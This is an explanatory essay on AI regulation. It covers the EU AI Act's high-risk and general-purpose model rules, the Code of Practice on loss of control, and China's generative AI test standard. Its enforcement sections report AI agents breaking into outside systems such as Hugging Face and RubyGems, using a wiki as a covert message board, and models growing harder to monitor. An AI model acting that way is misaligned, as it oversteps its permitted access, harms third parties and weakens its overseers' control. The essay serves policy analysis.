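| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reaches a level of accuracy and declares it in the instructions | "appropriate" |

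Before selling the tool, the provider assesses whether it meets these requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

The employer that buys the tool must follow the provider's instructions, which makes the provider's account of proper use legally binding on its customers. The employer must also assign trained staff to oversee the tool, tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

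Article 9 comes close to a rule about intended behavior, although the Act does not mention alignment. It requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system performs "consistently for [its] intended purpose". A CV-screening tool could fail this test if it had learned to favor a certain page layout because successful applicants in its training data used it. A tool with a bad purpose could pass if it carried out that purpose efficiently, although it might violate other requirements.

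### Who judges the remaining risk

Article 9 prescribes almost the same order of measures as Guide 51. Design changes come first, "as far as technically feasible", and training for the customer, where appropriate, comes last. The measures must leave only risk that "is judged to be acceptable".

Suppose the company decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, then tests it on 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters rated as qualified. (All figures are invented.) The tool rejects 40, or 4%, so it passes. But it rejects 12 of the 100 applicants who had taken a career break of more than a year, compared with 28 of the other 900, or about 3%. Many people who take such breaks are mothers, so the gap is a risk to equal treatment.

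The company removes employment dates from the data and tests again. The tool now rejects 5 of the 100 applicants with a career break and 36 of the other 900, or 4%. Its overall error rate has risen slightly, to 4.1%, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk from about nine percentage points to one. The company adds a warning for recruiters and judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The Act sets no numerical limit for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose, but the provider chooses them. The Act also doesn't specify who judges acceptability. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system, and an authority may disagree later. EU equality law still applies, so a judgment under Article 9 that a risk is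 acceptable wouldn't protect an employer that discriminates.

The standard can also rise as technology improves, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If competing tools eliminate the gap for career breaks by 2030, a company that still accepts the gap will find it harder to defend.

Article 9 is less clear about misuse. Providers must evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who rejects the bottom half of the list unread. But the clause on countermeasures refers only to risks identified for the system's intended use. A later paragraph refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, which would include those from misuse. Reading the article to require countermeasures for both kinds of risk fits the Act's aims better, and Article 14 supports this reading because it directs human oversight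 at both. Even so, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

### Compliant systems that present a risk

Under Article 82, a system can meet every requirement of the Act and still be too dangerous to leave as it is. For example, if most large employers in one region buy the CV tool, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects loses access to most local jobs at once. Each wrongful rejection then does more harm, even though the error rate is still 4.1%, as declared, the company's tests were sound and its paperwork is in order.

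A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect that a system poses a risk evaluates it. If the authority finds that the system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another protected public interest, it must order the company to remove the risk by a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The national government then informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the order was justified.

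The Act takes its definition of a product "presenting a risk" from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. A product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose or under foreseeable conditions of use. The provider therefore judges acceptability before sale under Article 9, and a public authority can judge it again afterwards.

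Companies can fairly complain that this clause makes compliance a less certain protection. But EU product law has long contained similar clauses, and without one, an authority would have to leave a harmful system alone because the drafters of the rules had failed to foresee the harm. The clause also partly answers the worry that providers set their own standard, but it works only after the system is on the market and only if an authority notices the problem.

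### What counts as a serious incident

Authorities learn of problems partly from the providers themselves, who must report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
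- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident includes malfunctions but isn't limited to them, so a system that works as designed can also cause one. If the CV tool leads an employer to discriminate illegally, that may count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The definition sets no minimum severity for such breaches, so read literally, it could cover a single unlawful rejection.

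If a hospital's AI system orders a lethal dose and a nurse notices in time, the near miss does not count as a serious incident under the Act, because nobody has died or suffered serious harm. The American definition of a control incident is broader in that it requires no harm. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.

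The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An early report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

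Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation that September. The Act leaves important points to such guidance, including how remote an "indirect" cause can be.

### Why the term fits general-purpose systems badly

Intended purpose works reasonably well for the CV tool because the company built it for one task. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and has the "capability to serve a variety of purposes". A chatbot that drafts emails, explains homework and writes code can also rank CVs, whether or not its provider planned for that.

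A broad intended purpose also makes other definitions in the Act hard to apply. If a provider describes its assistant as suitable for any task, hardly any use falls outside the intended purpose and counts as misuse. If the provider describes it as a writing aid, using it to rank CVs is misuse, even if the provider knows that thousands of recruiters do it. The performance of an assistant meant for any task is also hard to measure, because testers have no specification to test against. The provider cannot easily collect data representative of the people on whom customers will use the system either, since that might be anyone.

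Under Article 25, a customer that modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a small firm builds an internal CV screener on a general assistant whose terms forbid use in hiring, the firm could become responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of a product whose inner workings it has never seen. It's less clear whether an office manager who just pastes 50 CVs into the chat window has "modified" the assistant's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

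When a customer becomes the new provider, the original provider must normally help by sharing documentation and information about known failures, and by giving technical access. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and added fines for breaching them. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. This gives providers a second reason, besides avoiding the high-risk classification, to exclude high-risk uses in their terms.

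### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft, published on May 19, 2026, limits the effect of such exclusions. Under paragraph 12, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

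Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The European Commission wants any limits described clearly, concretely and coherently across all of a provider's materials. For example, an assistant whose usage policy prohibits hiring decisions would still be high-risk if the provider's website showed a recruiter with a ranked shortlist. An assistant whose policy allows CV screening "with human review" would also be high-risk, because CV screening is a listed use and human review doesn't change the class.

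This brings capability into a definition that the Act bases on the provider's statements. The Commission has a good argument where advertising promotes a high-risk use, because the definition expressly includes promotional materials. Its position is weaker where the provider says nothing about hiring, because the Act refers to the use "as specified" by the provider, while in the draft the Commission infers a purpose from the provider's failure to rule it out. Classification under the draft also depends more on whether a company describes its product consistently than on what the product does. A provider that excludes hiring in every document could apparently stay outside the high-risk class even if its assistant still ranks CVs on request.

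In the Omnibus, legislators looked beyond the provider's intended purpose for one kind of harm. The new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, applies to providers if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A provider that merely forbids such images in its usage policy could still breach the ban if the system readily produces them. The high-risk rules contain no equivalent test for an assistant that ranks CVs.

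### How companies and critics reacted

Smith wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) that paragraph 12 changes some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), counted more than 130 pages of examples in the draft and inferred that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

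Slaughter and May, writing in September 2026, found a "fundamental lack of clarity" in many of the Act's key definitions. Providers still don't know where one AI system ends and the next begins, which affects how much they must document and test. The firm also sees a conflict in how the Commission treats usage terms. Its separate transparency guidelines suggest that unauthorized use outside a provider's control shouldn't by itself trigger some duties, but the high-risk draft warns against relying on terms alone. Slaughter and May expects providers worried about output reaching the EU to combine strict usage terms, repeated notices to users and, where available, technical limits. It also expects some to delay or withhold features in Europe. It wants the Commission to specify what a provider can do to be safe from enforcement.

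The guidelines still appear to be in draft. The Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A provider that disagrees with paragraph 12 would therefore probably have to defend its view to a regulator before any court.

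### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves the technical meaning of words such as "appropriate" largely to harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write these standards, then publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). For example, if a standard described how to measure errors in CV screening, a provider could follow it instead of having to defend its own method.

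The Act therefore delegates definitions to harmonised standards and gives them legal effect. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance by other means must justify its approach. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as another means of complying. When an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it must indicate whether shortcomings in a standard were the cause.

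A standard may not settle how much risk is acceptable. It could set a maximum error rate for a particular use, or it could require the provider to choose and document its own limit. In the second case, the provider would decide how much risk to accept, much as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Why the high-risk duties were postponed

The standards were not ready in time. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect on July 27, six days before the original August 2 deadline.

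In Recital 40, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and alternative guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities. They conclude that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance too much. Because following the standards is voluntary, compliance was still possible without them, but harder and more expensive.

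Unclear terms had a smaller part in the official reasoning for the delay. Recital 7 says providers couldn't tell whether the old definition of "safety component" covered their systems, but gives this as a reason to rewrite the definition, not to delay the duties. The recitals do not attribute the delay to the terms "intended purpose" or "acceptable", and the Omnibus left both unchanged.

Uncertainty about classification still had political effects. The Commission missed its legal deadline of February 2, 2026 for the classification guidelines, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the delay played a key role in speeding up the Omnibus. The missed deadline can't have prompted the Omnibus proposal, which dates from November 2025. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause. The law firm William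 Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission delivered the guidance that industry had wanted in the same week that the EU postponed the deadlines by 16 and 12 months.

The postponement also affects articles that the Omnibus didn't formally delay. The duty to report serious incidents and Article 82 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so both provisions have little effect until then. Even afterwards, a CV tool that was on the market before that date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. If the tool is intended for public authorities, its provider has until August 2, 2030 to comply.

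## The EU's rules for the most capable models: systemic risk and human intent

The Omnibus delayed the Act's high-risk rules but left its rules for general-purpose models in force. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model. If the model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These extra duties depend on what the model can do, so a provider can't avoid them by describing its product narrowly.

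### High-impact capabilities and the compute presumption

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact must result from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't list dangerous tasks or specify how many models count as the most advanced.

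Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that its model will meet it. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough. These arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Its criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of compute.

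The comparison and the fixed number can give different results for the same model. Suppose one company trains an invented model, Alder, which has 200 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Two years later, another company uses better methods to train a second invented model, Birch, which has 40 billion parameters, on the same amount of data. This takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The scores below come from an invented test of general ability.

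| Model | Operations | Its score | Best score of any model at the time | High-impact capabilities? | Presumption applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder at release | 1.8 × 10^25 | 60% | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| Alder two years later | 1.8 × 10^25 | 60% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Birch at release | 3.6 × 10^24 | 94% | 95% | Yes | No |

The presumption still applies to Alder after two years, so its provider keeps the extra duties unless the provider persuades the Commission that the model no longer belongs in the class. Birch is below the threshold, but its provider must still notify the Commission because the duty applies to any model with high-impact capabilities. However, the provider may be the only one who knows how capable Birch is until it notifies the Commission or releases the model.

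Exempting Alder from the rules makes sense if a criminal could get more help from a newer model anyway, but less sense if the newer models have strong safeguards and Alder has weak ones, because the criminal would then choose Alder. Alder is still as dangerous as it was at release, even though newer models now rank above it. The fixed threshold guards against exempting a model because its rank has fallen, though the Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

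### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the guidelines set a threshold for the compute used in the modification, at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

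For Alder, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of medical text uses about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or one five-hundredth of the threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. The threshold spares ordinary customers from evaluating a model for weapons risks.

The threshold is a poor test for changes that remove a model's safeguards. Training a downloadable model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take even less compute than the hospital's fine-tuning, although it may change the risk far more. The Commission described the one-third figure as indicative, so it could still argue that such a change was significant. But someone who posts a model online after removing its safeguards would have little reason to expect that from the figure alone.

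### What Recital 110 adds

The Act mentions alignment in Recital 110 but in none of its articles. The recital lists dangers that "international approaches" have drawn attention to, starting with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

A recital can help a court decide what an unclear article means. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Recital 110 is good evidence that these risks include more than misuse by people. It shows that legislators also had in mind a model that acts against human intent with nobody misusing it.

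But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from a law's articles. The Commission therefore couldn't fine a company merely because its model was misaligned. It would have to show that the company breached a duty under the articles, for example by not assessing a large-scale risk from the misalignment.

### Loss of control and misalignment in the Code of Practice

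The Act leaves much of the method for assessing systemic risk to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance, but according to the chapter, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. It therefore has less legal force than a harmonised standard.

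According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The chapter describes loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A developer's safety framework from August 2025, collected by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the same description of loss of control.

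This is more specific than most legal uses of the phrase, but it doesn't say how often "reliably" means. If a company can stop its agent within a minute in 999 attempts out of 1,000, that may be reliable enough for an agent that books meetings but not for one that can copy itself to other computers. The chapter leaves the signatory to work out how reliable is enough in its risk scenarios.

An appendix lists the features of a model that can give rise to systemic risk. Some are capabilities, such as hacking or evading human oversight. Others are "propensities", meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. They include:

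- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive people
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance and invented facts
- "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties and other people's legal interests
- power-seeking, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals
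- collusion or conflict with other AI systems

A signatory that finds one of these tendencies in its model must examine whether the tendency could lead to a systemic risk, and then deal with that risk. Finding the tendency doesn't break the Code, but a signatory that tested only what its model can do, and not what it tends to do, would not be following the chapter.

### Whose intent counts

The chapter doesn't define human intent, so it leaves open whose intent counts. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the same question open. However, the chapter's reporting rules suggest that the developer's intent counts. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, specifying how the signatory intends the model to operate. The report covers the principles the model should follow, how it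 should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. The developer therefore defines the intended behavior, and the AI Office can compare the model's behavior with that definition.

The separate entry on human values limits what a company can achieve by writing a convenient specification. If a developer instructs its model to secretly collect users' medical details and the model does so, the model is aligned with the developer's intent, but it disregards fundamental rights and probably counts as lawless too. The entry on values is broader than the one on intent and harder to test, because people disagree more about values than about what a document tells a model to do.

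### What would show misalignment

The simplest evidence of misalignment is a model that breaks its own specification. For example, a tester gives an agent a task, tells it to stay within one computer network, and records whether it leaves. Leaving once doesn't prove misalignment, because the agent may have misunderstood where the network ended. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model guessed credentials it had treated as within the scope of the test. If that account is right, the model was trying to do what its testers wanted but was mistaken about the scope. A model that knowingly crossed the boundary would be better evidence of misalignment. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the exact instructions, the full log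 of actions and, where it exists, a record of the model's reasoning.

A clean test doesn't prove much about rare behavior. If an agent stays within bounds in all of 1,000 independent trials, the true rate of violations could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials). If customers give the agent a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations daily. This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in use, which fails if the model can recognize a test.

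### How signatories decide what risk is acceptable

The chapter requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable". As under Article 9 of the Act, the provider is the first to judge whether they are, but the chapter is stricter about how the provider must make that judgment.

For each of the four specified risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. When it applies the tiers to a model, it must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability or safeguards that stop working. If the risk isn't acceptable, the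 signatory can't proceed as planned and must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

Two companies can follow all these steps and reach opposite results. In a hypothetical example, both test their models on the same 100 hacking tasks. One company requires strong safeguards for any model that completes 40 tasks and subtracts a margin of 10, so it acts at 30. The other sets its tier at 70 with a margin of 5, so it acts at 65. A model that completes 50 tasks needs strong safeguards at the first company but not at the second. The chapter gives no number that would settle the disagreement, but the AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days and can ask the second company why 65 is safe when a competitor acts at 30.

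A signatory must also review its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is a near miss involving its own model or a similar one, even though a near miss doesn't count as a serious incident under the Act.

### Comparison with a model already found safe

A signatory can save work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know the reference model well, as it does its own earlier models, and must have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

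For each risk, the signatory then checks that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and has no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the model meets all three conditions, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

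This is sensible for a company that releases a smaller and cheaper version of a model it has already tested, but the method suits capabilities better than misalignment. Benchmarks can show that a new model is no better at hacking than the old one, but they show little about whether a different training method has made it more likely to hack without permission. The condition on behavior covers only differences the company knows about, and outside evaluators might have found others. If the company wrongly accepted the reference model's risks, it may also accept the same risks in every similar model that follows.

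### Reporting incidents

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The deadlines for disrupted infrastructure, deaths and other serious harm are the same as those for high-risk systems. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes.

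The category for cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's own list of serious incidents and includes cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. A signatory may therefore have to report an attack by its agent even if nobody is hurt. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law doesn't fully settle how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

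### Who signed, and how precise the Code is

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider that hasn't signed must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, while signatories benefit from increased trust.

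The chapter is most precise about procedure, specifying who receives which document and within how many days. For the level of risk, it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, explain that because AI is developing rapidly, it is important to interpret the text according to its purpose so that it stays effective. In many cases the chapter also requires signatories to match at least the state of the art, which raises the standard as methods improve.

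Critics accept much of this but doubt that anyone checks what providers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a problem.

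These criticisms seem stronger than the complaint that the terms are vague. A regulator can define "acceptable" more precisely over time by rejecting weak justifications, but only if it has enough staff to examine them. In the months before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

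### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer as well as for breaking the underlying rules, and that it normally holds a dialogue with the company before issuing any order.

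The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. More than 30 companies received them, and those with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

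Incidents soon became the main subject. OpenAI had notified the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But in September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI filed none. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

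*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

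### Do the rules reach a model in testing?

Many of these incidents occurred inside company tests, which the Act covers poorly. Its exclusion for research and testing before release applies here too, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use only for research or prototyping at that stage. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

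The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk, including loss of control, runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this view, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Signatories to the Code have also accepted that they should manage risks before release.

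The Commission's argument is good for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because its provider had to assess the model's risks and an escape during testing is plainly relevant to that assessment. The argument is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because without a release there may be no provider in the Act's sense. If so, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the rules as long as it used the model only for research, even if the model attacked someone else's computers.

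The Commission may soon have to defend its view. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. As of December 6, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

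## China's rules for generative AI: safety as a pass rate

China's standard for chatbots and other generative AI requires at least 90% of a model's answers in a test to be free of 31 listed risks, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets each company judge how much risk is acceptable. The Chinese government also decides much of what is on the list, so developers have less say over their models' intended behavior than under most of the texts above.

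### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. CSET used "safety" in most of its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not sabotage. The standard's official English title uses "security", as does *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft. But TC260, the national cybersecurity committee that administers the standard, uses "safety" in the English title of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

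Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" makes the standard look narrower than it is. The standard requires providers to check their models for hidden backdoors, which English speakers would call a security issue, and to prevent answers that endanger someone's health, which they would call a safety issue. *Anquan* is also the word used in the Chinese term for national security, so drafters can call a politically forbidden answer an *anquan* risk while using the word in its ordinary sense. A Chinese "safety" score therefore measures something quite different from safety as ISO defines it, which is freedom from intolerable risk.

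### Required and forbidden output

The binding rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and don't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of 12 values, which includes patriotism and harmony. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and to respect other people's privacy, reputation, health and intellectual property. It requires only "effective measures"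 to increase accuracy and reliability.

The provider is legally responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't attribute a forbidden answer to the user. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, report to the authorities and correct the model, for example through further training. The provider must also disclose what its service is for, but the limits in Article 4 apply however it describes the product. Under the EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, a provider can change its duties by describing its product differently.

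### From the rules to a question bank

The Measures don't specify how a provider shows that its own measures are effective. TC260 filled this gap in February 2024 with a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding by itself. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

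The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. To test for them, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month.

| Category | Risks | Example | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting separatism | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by age or region of origin | 50 | 450 |
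| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Infringing privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross factual errors | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870 among the risks.

The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each to test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse and must cover the first two categories. The other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused to discuss politics at all would fail.

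A provider must reject a training data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 items of the filtered data, and at least 96% must pass.

### A sample test

Suppose a company tests two versions of an invented chatbot, using the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Test | Sample | Required result | First version | Second version |
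|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean (90%) | 932 | 926 |
| Software checks answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean (90%) | 916 | 911 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused (95%) | 291 | 286 |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refused (5%) | 24 | 13 |

The first version fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. The company retrains it to refuse less often. The second version gives slightly more bad answers and answers a few more questions it should refuse, but it passes all four tests. The two refusal limits stop a company from scoring high with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

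The 90% rate is in the standard's main text, but the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

The test measures the model's raw output, before any filter, and many of its questions are meant to provoke bad answers, which most users don't try to do. A 90% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the public sees a forbidden answer one time in ten. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which they update weekly, and they monitor the service after launch.

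The pass rate doesn't show which kinds of questions a model failed. If the bank contains 2,000 questions, including only the required 140 on other people's rights, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 70 of those 140. A model that failed all of them, by revealing private details or defaming people, would still score about 93% if its other answers were all acceptable. Every failure counts equally, so an answer that promotes terrorism lowers the score by the same amount as one that violates business ethics.

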